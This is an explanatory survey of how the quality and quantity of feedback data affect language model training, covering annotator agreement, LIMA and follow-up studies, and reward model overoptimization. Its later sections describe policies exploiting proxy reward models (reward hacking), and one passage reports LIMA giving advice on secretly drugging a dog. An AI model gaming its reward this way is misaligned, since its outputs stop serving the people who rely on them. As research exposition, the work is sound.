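# Quality versus Quantity of Feedback Data in Training Language Models

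## What feedback data is and how its quality is measured

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. The pretrained model continues a passage fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further on feedback to turn it into an assistant. The feedback takes two forms. A demonstration is a prompt paired with a good answer for the model to imitate. A comparison, or preference pair, is a prompt with two answers and a label marking the better one.

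Demonstrations and comparisons both cost money, and a fixed budget buys either a few items made carefully or many made quickly. The best-known example in favor of fewer, better items is LIMA, a 2023 model fine-tuned on about a thousand selected demonstrations. Other projects have collected millions of comparisons. The right choice depends on the kind of feedback and on what "quality" means, and the published figures for label quality measure several different things.

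### One prompt through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the three-stage training method that most later work starts from. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into a set of models named InstructGPT. One of the paper's sample prompts is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, a contractor writes five such ideas, and training raises the probability the model assigns to that text. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors and some 13,000 prompts for this stage. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes between four and nine answers to the career prompt, and a contractor ranks them. Four ranked answers yield six comparisons, and nine yield 36. A reward model, which scores answers numerically, then trains on comparisons from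 about 33,000 prompts. The comparisons from one prompt overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them all together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they kept each prompt's comparisons together as one training item. A raw count of comparisons can therefore overstate how much information a dataset contains.

The third stage needs no new labels. The policy, the language model that writes the answers, produces a reply to the career prompt, and the reward model scores it. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy toward replies that score higher. The reward model and this optimization step together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

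To get from comparisons to scores, the reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests. If d is the reward of answer A minus the reward of answer B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then d = 1 and the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of winning. With equal scores the chance is 50 percent, and with a gap of 2 it is 88 percent. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labelled winner. At a gap of 1, that loss is 0.31 if the label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B, and a label for B makes training adjust the scores almost three times as strongly. The formula also predicts that 27 percent of labels at this gap will favour B, so a label for B need not be a mistake.

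The reward model's score is called a proxy reward because it only stands in for human judgment. A policy optimized too far against it starts to produce worse answers, a failure known as overoptimization. Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point. They take the logarithm of how many times more probable each of the optimized policy's answers has become since optimization began, then average over the answers. The result is in nats, and zero means no change. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) subtracted a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to limit this change. One of its summarization policies moved 1.8 nats under a strong penalty, and another moved 19 under a weak one.

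Best-of-n sampling optimizes answers without training the policy. The developer draws n answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. The divergence from the original policy is given by ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 nats for n = 8 and 5.2 for n = 512. Going from 8 samples to 512 therefore takes 64 times the computation and adds four nats of divergence.

Human labels are now one of several sources of feedback. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the price of one human preference label at a dollar or more as of 2026, compared with less than a cent for a label from a strong language model. Models now write most demonstrations, while people supply prompts and work on the hardest tasks. For comparisons, academic teams get similar results from AI labels, but leading companies guard their human data as a competitive advantage, and Lambert considers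 the exact balance of human and AI labels in the latest models unknown. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, developers can reward correctness directly. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert says to use preferences when there is no right answer. Rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model checks one at a time, can be used for some tasks that fall between these two cases.

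### What "quality" refers to

The quality of a demonstration depends mainly on how good the answer is, since the model imitates whatever the text contains. Stiennon and colleagues point out that this kind of training pushes the model to assign probability to every demonstration, including poor ones. A comparison is good if its label correctly identifies the better answer, even if both answers are wrong. A set of mediocre answers that would make bad demonstrations can therefore make excellent comparisons.

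Quality also depends on the collection as a whole, including its variety and its relevance to the task. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening and accepted at most 200 from any one user, so that no single customer's habits would dominate. They also fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3 on public collections of language tasks, one on about a million examples from FLAN and the other on about a million from T0. On prompts from customers, both models did slightly worse than the one trained on the contractors' demonstrations. Public collections favour classification and question answering because programs can grade them, but these tasks made up only about 18 percent of customers' use.

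Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, observe that little is known about when one preference dataset is better than another, or even what "better" means. They compare datasets by size, by label noise and by how much the two answers in a pair differ. A finding about one of these properties may not apply to the others. For example, evidence that a thousand excellent answers are enough for fine-tuning does not show how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate.

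### Random and systematic error

Annotators make random errors when they misclick or lose concentration. These errors are unrelated to the features of the answers, so they largely cancel out with enough labels. Systematic errors favour a feature, such as length or flattery, and collecting more labels of the same kind only trains the reward model to favour that feature more strongly.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested whether early AI judges favored answers for their position or their length. When the order of two similar answers was swapped, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65 percent of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24 percent, mostly because Claude-v1 picked whichever answer came first. In the length test, 23 answers were padded with a reworded copy of a list they already contained. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91 percent of the time, and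 GPT-4 about 9 percent. These models are long out of date, but the two faults call for different treatment. Shuffling the order turns a preference for first place into random error, because neither answer gains from it on average, but it doesn't reduce a preference for length, because the longer answer is longer in either position.

Whether a preference for longer text counts as an error depends on the standard used to judge quality. Stiennon and colleagues' policies produced longer summaries than the human references, and correcting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the policies' summaries by about five percentage points, to roughly 65 percent. But a longer summary can cover more of the post, so some of the preference for length may have been justified.

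As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data as the reverse. But human data is not always low-bias. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets of human ratings. The majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Having fewer voters would flip some verdicts by chance, but the team found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, which random error would not explain. Judgments about harm are an unfavourable case, though, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably hold stable preferences where one answer is clearly better.

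### Agreement between annotators

Most comparisons have no known correct answer, so teams measure how often people agree. Guessing would give 50 percent agreement. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's questions from a shared pool and also labeled some pairs themselves. Labelers matched the researchers 77 percent of the time on one subset and about 73 percent across the reward model's training data, while the researchers matched one another 73 percent of the time. For InstructGPT, the contractors who produced the training data agreed on 72.6 percent of comparisons. Shen and colleagues quote 76 percent for summarization and 73 percent for general instructions, and figures in that range are now commonly cited for early RLHF.

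Other projects reported lower agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, reported about 63 percent agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the authors agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time, but they were choosing among four answers, where guessing gives 25 percent.

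Agreement also depends on how hard the pairs are to compare. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed on about 65 percent of the hardest pairs, two samples from the same policy, and on about 80 percent of the easiest. A team can therefore raise its agreement rate by choosing easier pairs, but *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that a dataset built to maximize agreement may offer only superficial things to learn. The question matters too. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 61.65 percent of the time when asked for one overall preference, compared with 69 percent for helpfulness and 66.5 percent for safety when asked about each separately.

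### Noise estimates and the actual error rate

The label noise rate is the share of comparisons whose label contradicts the standard taken as true. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) gives a range of 20 to 40 percent, which combines figures from several papers that used different standards.

Their entry for human annotators, 19 to 37 percent, is the rate at which people disagreed with each other in the MT-Bench study. They agreed 81 percent of the time with ties left out and 63 percent with ties included. These disagreement rates treat another person's vote as the truth, and the larger one also counts cases in which one person saw a tie and another did not. Most of the annotators were graduate students, whom the researchers treated as experts.

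Reward models are judged against human labels. Gao and colleagues list the rate at which a reward model disagrees with the human choice as 26.3 percent on SHP, a dataset of answers from Reddit. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead judge the labels against a model. They use Cleanlab, software that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions, and put the share of such labels at 47.8 percent in SHP, 39 percent in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 1.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF. They also treat answers one at a time, although each label only ranks one answer relative to another, and this probably inflates the two high figures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a lower rule of thumb, that between 5 and 20 percent of labels are flipped relative to the true preference.

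The noise rate is exact only in simulations. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a large model, used its score as the gold reward, and counted every label that contradicted that score as noise.

Disagreement between two people is not the error rate of either. Suppose a correct label exists and each annotator misses it with probability p, independently of the other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Setting this equal to 25 percent gives p of about 15 percent. Applied to published agreement figures, the calculation gives error rates well below the disagreement:

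| Annotators and task | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, labelers | 72% | 17% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, training labelers | 72.6% | 16% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, held-out labelers | 77.3% | 13% |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall preference | 61.65% | 26% |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness alone | 69% | 19% |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ties left out | 81% | 11% |

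A result from Stiennon and colleagues allows a rough check of whether annotators err independently. If their labelers and researchers did so at the implied rates, a majority vote of three labelers should match a researcher about 79 percent of the time, compared with 72 or 73 percent for a single labeler. In the study, agreement rose from 72 to 77 percent. Errors therefore seem close to independent for this task, though the smaller gain is consistent with annotators sometimes making the same mistake.

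Shared mistakes matter because agreement statistics can't detect them. If annotators' errors aren't assumed to be independent, the error rate equals half the disagreement rate plus the share of pairs that both annotators get wrong. With 25 percent disagreement, the error rate is 12.5 percent plus that unknown share. If both annotators wrongly prefer the longer answer on 10 percent of all pairs, the true error rate is 22.5 percent.

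The calculation also assumes that a correct label exists. Ghafouri and colleagues say that disagreement mainly reflects random error when annotators understand the question the same way, hold stable views, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. Annotators may understand "helpful" differently, with one taking it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds cases in which several answers are legitimately acceptable, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) questions whether a rater's target stays fixed. However, Stiennon and colleagues' researchers reached about 95 percent agreement on pairs they had discussed, so much of the disagreement about summaries can be resolved, unless the researchers were merely deferring to each other.

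Some disagreement between labelers remains. In one hard case that Stiennon and colleagues published, four labelers chose a summary that conveyed more of a post but contained an inaccuracy, and three chose an accurate one that missed the point. The instructions gave more weight to the essence of a post than to accuracy but set no fixed rule for trading one against the other, so it is hard to say that the three were wrong.

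## Choosing demonstrations: LIMA and the tests of its claim

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. They were testing their "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training.

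### Selecting the thousand examples

Online communities supplied 750 of the examples: 400 from the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 of the other 250 from scratch and lightly edited 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, a public collection of language tasks, though they describe all 250 as manually written.

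On Stack Exchange, the team sampled across sites so that the largest would not dominate, then took high-scoring questions whose top answer had a score of at least 10. Automatic filters dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. The team selected Reddit examples by hand because the most popular replies there tend to be jokes. For their own prompts, the researchers wrote answers in one consistent tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Pairing prompts on many subjects with answers that resemble one another follows from the hypothesis that the model can learn one way of answering and apply it to everything it already knows.

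The set contains about 750,000 tokens (word fragments), and the team trained the model on it for up to 15 passes. As training continued, the model got worse at predicting held-out text but wrote better answers, so the team chose the final version by checking its answers to 50 development prompts.

### The human study

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other systems on 300 new prompts. They could choose either answer or say that neither was significantly better. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43 percent of cases against GPT-4, 46 percent against Anthropic's Claude, 58 percent against Google's Bard and 65 percent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Although the 58 percent figure includes ties, Bard won more often than LIMA did. With 300 prompts, sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way.

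These results show that a thousand examples can produce a usable assistant, but they do not isolate the effect of RLHF. DaVinci003, Bard, Claude and GPT-4 all started from different pretrained models than LIMA did, so LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 could come from its base model, LLaMA. A cleaner test would have been to apply RLHF to LIMA and compare the two versions. Because LIMA was not trained on preference comparisons, it gives no direct evidence about preference labels.

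Only one of the models compared with LIMA shared its base model, the 65B LLaMA. The team made this model by fine-tuning LLaMA on the 52,000 machine-generated examples in the Alpaca dataset, and crowd workers preferred LIMA's answers more often. But the two datasets differ in quality as well as size, so this comparison cannot show whether 52,000 examples of LIMA's quality would have produced a better model than LIMA.

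### Quality, variety and quantity in the 7B experiments

To separate these factors, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different datasets. They used at least 2,000 examples because training was less stable with 1,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo then graded five answers to each test prompt for helpfulness on a six-point scale.

Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by 0.5 points. Filtered Stack Exchange data also led to higher grades than wikiHow data, whose answers are good but whose prompts all ask how to do something. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the prompts, but acknowledge that the two sources differ in other ways. The grade stayed flat as they increased the amount of filtered Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold.

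The grading instructions weaken all three results. They reserve the top score for answers that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and they never mention accuracy. The quality filter kept lists and removed short answers, so part of the half-point gain may reflect layout and length. The plateau may also reflect the grading, because a model may quickly learn to write complete, well-organized answers and then keep improving in ways this grader does not measure. The added data also came from only one source, and new kinds of prompt might have helped.

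Adding a few examples to the full-size model's training data helped it with formats it lacked. LIMA's thousand examples contained no conversations, and in ten test chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the team added 30 dialogues and retrained from the pretrained model, it failed on 1 of 46. Separately, adding six examples with strict layout requirements enabled it to write structured documents, including a marketing plan, a type of document not among the six.

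Safety improved less. The training set included 13 harmful or toxic prompts paired with full or partial refusals. On 30 sensitive test prompts, LIMA responded safely to 80 percent, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give a celebrity's address, yet it gave dosing advice to someone who wanted to secretly drug a neighbor's dog. It failed more often when the intent was implicit, where the model has to recognize the harm as well as phrase a refusal.

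### Tasks with checkable answers

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, replaced helpfulness ratings with tasks that have right answers or checkable requirements. They fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples and found that accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

P = a · D^(1/b),

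where a and b depend on the model and the task. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The curve gives 35 percent accuracy at 100 examples, 48 percent at 1,000 and 62 percent at the full 7,500. The value of b determines how much extra data helps. The table shows the relative gain in accuracy that the published curves imply for a tenfold increase in examples.

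| Task (training data) | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 35% | 59% | 52% |
| Multi-step questions (SubQA) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Coding (StarCoder) | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| Following instructions (Conifer) | 21% | 28% | 26% |
| Following instructions (Dolly) | 12% | 16% | 17% |

So performance keeps improving past a thousand examples, but with diminishing returns. The curves also show that the relevance of examples can matter more than their number. The instruction-following benchmark, IFEval, checks explicit constraints such as length and layout. Conifer's prompts contain such constraints, unlike Dolly's. For Llama 3 8B, the predicted score is about 52 with 500 Conifer examples and 49 with 15,000 Dolly examples. These two curves are less reliable than the one for mathematics because results on instruction following were less regular.

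The same team also trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's dataset. The resulting model solved 14.7 percent of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 46.5 percent for a version trained on 1,000 GSM8K examples. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4 percent of the time and the more accurate model 0.24 percent. On multi-step questions, GPT-4o favored the more accurate model by 57 percent to 20, so preference ratings do not always mislead. But they can fail to reflect a threefold difference in accuracy, and LIMA's main evidence consists of such ratings.

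Raghavendra and colleagues found support for part of the hypothesis. Format errors nearly stopped falling after 100 training examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. The researchers also trained models on 100 news events from after the pretraining cutoff. A base model trained on the events correctly answered 37 percent of the questions that required combining an event with another fact. A model first trained on multi-step reasoning, using data that contained no new facts, correctly answered 55 percent, an improvement that is hard to describe as a change of format.

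### A definition based on program length

The dispute depends partly on what it means for a model to have "learned" an ability already. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a measurable version. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when given θ.

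The program's length includes any prompt, training data or added weights it needs, but not the model itself. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

No procedure can compute the shortest length, so the team looked for short programs and treated their lengths as upper bounds. Some programs gave the model a compressed prompt, others fine-tuned it on compressed examples, and others added a small set of trained weights. The models were SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion). Before adaptation, they solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the larger Olmo 3 to 72.2 percent, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 percent. Much longer programs added little beyond that. On English-to-French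 translation, a program of about 500 bytes raised the smaller Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

SmolLM3 was harder to adapt. Its pretrained version approached its best GSM8K score, 58.4 percent, only with programs of around 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of all its weights. After its developers' post-training, it reached 82.8 percent, and making the programs longer than about a kilobyte barely changed the score. That post-training included GSM8K training data, which may explain some of the change.

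This account is compatible with the power laws. A little information can bring a model to a good score, while the last few points require far more, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that reaching the maximum may take a great deal. But the definition doesn't set how short the program or how high the score must be, so it is hard to say what result would refute the hypothesis. The definition is also of limited use for planning a dataset, because it counts only the length of the finished program. A few kilobytes of added weights could come from training on thousands of demonstrations that someone had to write.

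### Small and large sets for reasoning

Since 2025, much of the work on small demonstration sets has been about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. A stronger "teacher" model usually writes the demonstrations.

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, had a Google model generate the reasoning, and then selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety of subject. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on this selection scored 50.0 percent on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. Training on the full set gave 53.3 percent, and training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7 percent. The exam has only 30 problems, so the full set's lead over the selection is one problem, and the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better for the full set.

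Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, reached 57.1 percent on the same exam with 817 examples and the same base model. The 114,000 examples of an early OpenThoughts dataset gave 50.2 percent. Like *LIMA*, *LIMO* argues that the examples bring out knowledge the model acquired in pretraining. The best evidence it gives is that Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size with less mathematics in its pretraining, scored only 10.0 percent after training on the same examples.

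Both projects relied on more than their small training sets. Each started from a version of Qwen2.5 already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Muennighoff and colleagues paid to generate all 59,000 solutions before discarding most of them, and Ye and colleagues filtered tens of millions of problems. The saving was in training, which took 7 GPU-hours on the selected thousand examples and 394 on all 59,000. A model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples, also by supervised fine-tuning alone, scored 72.6 percent on the exam.

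The most systematic study, *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), found that more data kept helping. The team ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and performance rose as the dataset grew from 316 to 31,600 examples. The model trained on their final set of 1.2 million examples scored 53.3 percent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 38.7 percent for their previous dataset of about a million. Because the two datasets were similar in size, most of the improvement came from better questions and a better teacher.

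Some of their findings conflict with common ideas of quality. Drawing coding questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3, compared with 36.4 from sixteen sources. LIMA's result favored variety, but LIMA had to handle any request, while these benchmarks cover mathematics, code and science. Collecting 16 answers to each question was an effective way to enlarge the dataset. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) had likewise found, with older models, that extra answers were more useful than extra prompts. Guha and colleagues also found no significant benefit from removing answers that seemed wrong.

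Correctness seems to matter little for this kind of demonstration. Only 53.6 percent of the answers in the s1 selection were right. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained one model on solutions with correct final answers and another on solutions with incorrect ones. The model trained on incorrect solutions did as well or slightly better on most measures. They suggest that the failed solutions came from harder problems, where even an unsuccessful attempt contains useful reasoning. This would not carry over to demonstrations that are useful for their facts, such as answers to medical questions.

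Their main experiment shows that a large dataset can look worse than a small one simply because the model has seen each example too few times. With the number of training updates fixed, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 for either one pass over 51,200 examples or 128 passes over 400. The model trained on the small set scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher. After a single pass, the model finished only 24 percent of its answers before the length limit, compared with about 89 percent after 32 passes over a smaller set. Much of the advantage may therefore come from learning when to end an answer, which is a matter of format. More data still helped when the teacher was strong. With four times as many updates, the best share of problems solved in at least one attempt rose from 55.0 to 66.6 percent. With a weak teacher, it fell from 54.0 to 49.5 percent.

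### Deciding the size of a demonstration set

The first question is whether the pretrained model lacks a format or an ability. Dozens of examples may be enough to teach a format, as LIMA's dialogues were. Skills that involve many dependent steps can keep improving with far more. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a software agent's success rate at resolving programming issues rose from 6.2 to 57.8 percent as its demonstrations increased from none to 60,000, with little gain after 48,000. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), a chemistry model's score rose from 19.3 to 32.5 as its filtered examples increased from 50,000 to 360,000, and the gains had not leveled off.

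A small set can also match a large one because the large one was poor. In *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), training on 5,000 selected mathematics examples matched the result of OpenThinker-7B, which had trained on 89,000. But OpenThinker-7B is an early model from the OpenThoughts project, and its score on the 2025 AIME was less than half that of the project's later model. The best selection method also varies. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the value of hard examples depends on the model's capacity and the length of training, so a rule that works for a 32-billion-parameter model may fail for a smaller one.

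When a model must learn several behaviors, the mixture of training data matters as much as the amount. *MOSAIC* (Dou and Yang, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one million tokens of safety, borderline-harmless and instruction-following data. With a random mixture, the model's IFEval score fell from 74.7 to 47.3, and it refused many more harmless requests. A mixture chosen over five rounds of testing raised the score to 78.2 without a general rise in refusals, although it blocked fewer attacks than the random mixture. A team whose data covers only some of the behaviors it wants will gain more from examples of the missing behaviors than from more examples of those already covered.

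A developer can estimate how many examples to collect for a single skill by training on a quarter, a half and all of a pilot set, each time with enough passes for the score to level off. The score should measure the skill itself, since a preference rating may stop rising once the format is right. On the GSM8K curve for Llama 3 8B, going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples adds about 4.5 points, while going from 5,000 to 6,000 adds about 1.4. If each thousand examples costs the same, a point costs about three times as much in the second case, and a few hundred harder or more relevant examples may be a better use of the money.

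## How many comparisons to collect and how hard to optimize against them

After a model has learned from demonstrations, its developer must decide how many comparisons to collect for the reward model and how far to optimize the policy against it. These choices are linked because a reward model trained on few comparisons makes more mistakes, and strong optimization exploits them. Studying this link with human labelers is expensive because a scaling law requires many measurements of true quality, each of which requires many fresh labels.

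### A reward model in place of the labelers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the labelers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they treated as the gold reward. They generated pairs of answers with a fine-tuned GPT-3 model and used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs. The answer with the higher gold score was always labeled the winner, so the labels contain no noise. They held back 10 percent of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

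The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Scores on single prompts are erratic, though, and the clean curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

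### Two formulas for the gold reward

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average gold reward to zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward R:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

The coefficient a governs the early rise and b the later loss. Their values depend on the reward model and on the optimization method.

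The reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·ln d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the reward is bd.

Suppose that a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n (these coefficients are invented). The peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats. The earlier formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, equals 4 at about 147 samples.

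| Samples (invented example) | KL in nats | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers is worse than choosing from six. The curve is flat near the peak, so choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 147 wastes computation but lowers quality only slightly.

For reinforcement learning, the values a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, also invented, put the peak at d = exp(1.5) = 4.5, or 20 nats, with a gold reward of 0.90. A better reward model that lowered b to 0.16 would move the peak to 70 nats and raise the gold reward there to 1.34. Because the peak distance depends exponentially on 1/b, a small improvement in the reward model can allow much more optimization.

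Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at the starting point, which can't be right, and in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that a quadratic in d fit their own results about as well.

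*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the conversion from n to KL gives only an upper bound on the true divergence. The bound is accurate when the model is unlikely to draw the same answer twice, as with long free-form text. But if a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n becomes.

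A KL budget that works for one method doesn't carry over to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Lambert puts it at about ten times as much in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at any given KL distance and acted like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

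A developer without a gold model can still look for the peak by asking people to rate answers at several strengths of optimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that the true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point. If ratings have risen and then clearly fallen, more samples will not bring them back up. But the theorem also allows a fall followed by a rise, so an early decline alone doesn't rule out a later recovery.

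Scoring the policy on new prompts with the same reward model can't reveal the peak, because the policy gets better at earning proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones. Lambert uses this fact to distinguish overoptimization from overfitting. As a check, Anthropic split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized the policy against one and scored it with the other. This exposes errors specific to one half of the data, but it misses errors that run through all of it, because both reward models share them.

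Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with DPO and two related methods, all of which skip the reward model. With the loosest KL limits, the policy was often at its best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

### The effect of more comparisons

Gao and colleagues' reward models of all sizes barely improved on guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, and larger reward models generally improved faster.

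To check whether the small datasets had simply given too few training steps, the team made four passes over 2,000 comparisons. The gold reward did not change, whereas one pass over 8,000 comparisons raised it substantially. The loss on held-out comparisons also improved more with new comparisons than with repetition. It was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 with 8,000 comparisons, where guessing gives 0.693. Repetition had helped Kopiczko and colleagues' reasoning model, which had to learn how to finish an answer, but a reward model has to learn which differences between answers matter, and repeating the same pairs doesn't show it new differences.

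The figure of 2,000 comparisons is a poor guide to the minimum for a current model. It comes from one 2022 model family, and Gao and colleagues mention that some of OpenAI's internal findings contradicted the result that larger reward models need as many comparisons as smaller ones before they begin to improve. A developer can find the threshold for a new project by training on a few hundred comparisons, then a few thousand, and checking when the held-out loss begins to drop.

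Larger reward models also overoptimized less. With 90,000 comparisons, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The size of the policy made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that using a reward model larger than the policy it trains can help. They trained 4-billion-parameter models to write stories, using reward models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that compared two stories at a time. Among reward models that gave only a verdict, the largest led to the best stories according to a gold model. Among those that reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the largest.

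Raychev and colleagues also found that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy. When they compared successive versions of one judge during its training, the version with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3 percent. This complicates a suggestion by Gao and colleagues, who found weak evidence that two reward models with equal held-out loss would be equally robust to optimization. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can identify a reward model that has learned nothing, but a developer choosing between two good ones should optimize a policy against each and compare the answers.

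### Why the gold reward falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use two versions of it to interpret their coefficients.

The regressional version concerns noise in the proxy's scores. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed around zero. Among answers with a given proxy score, the average gold reward is

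proxy score × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)).

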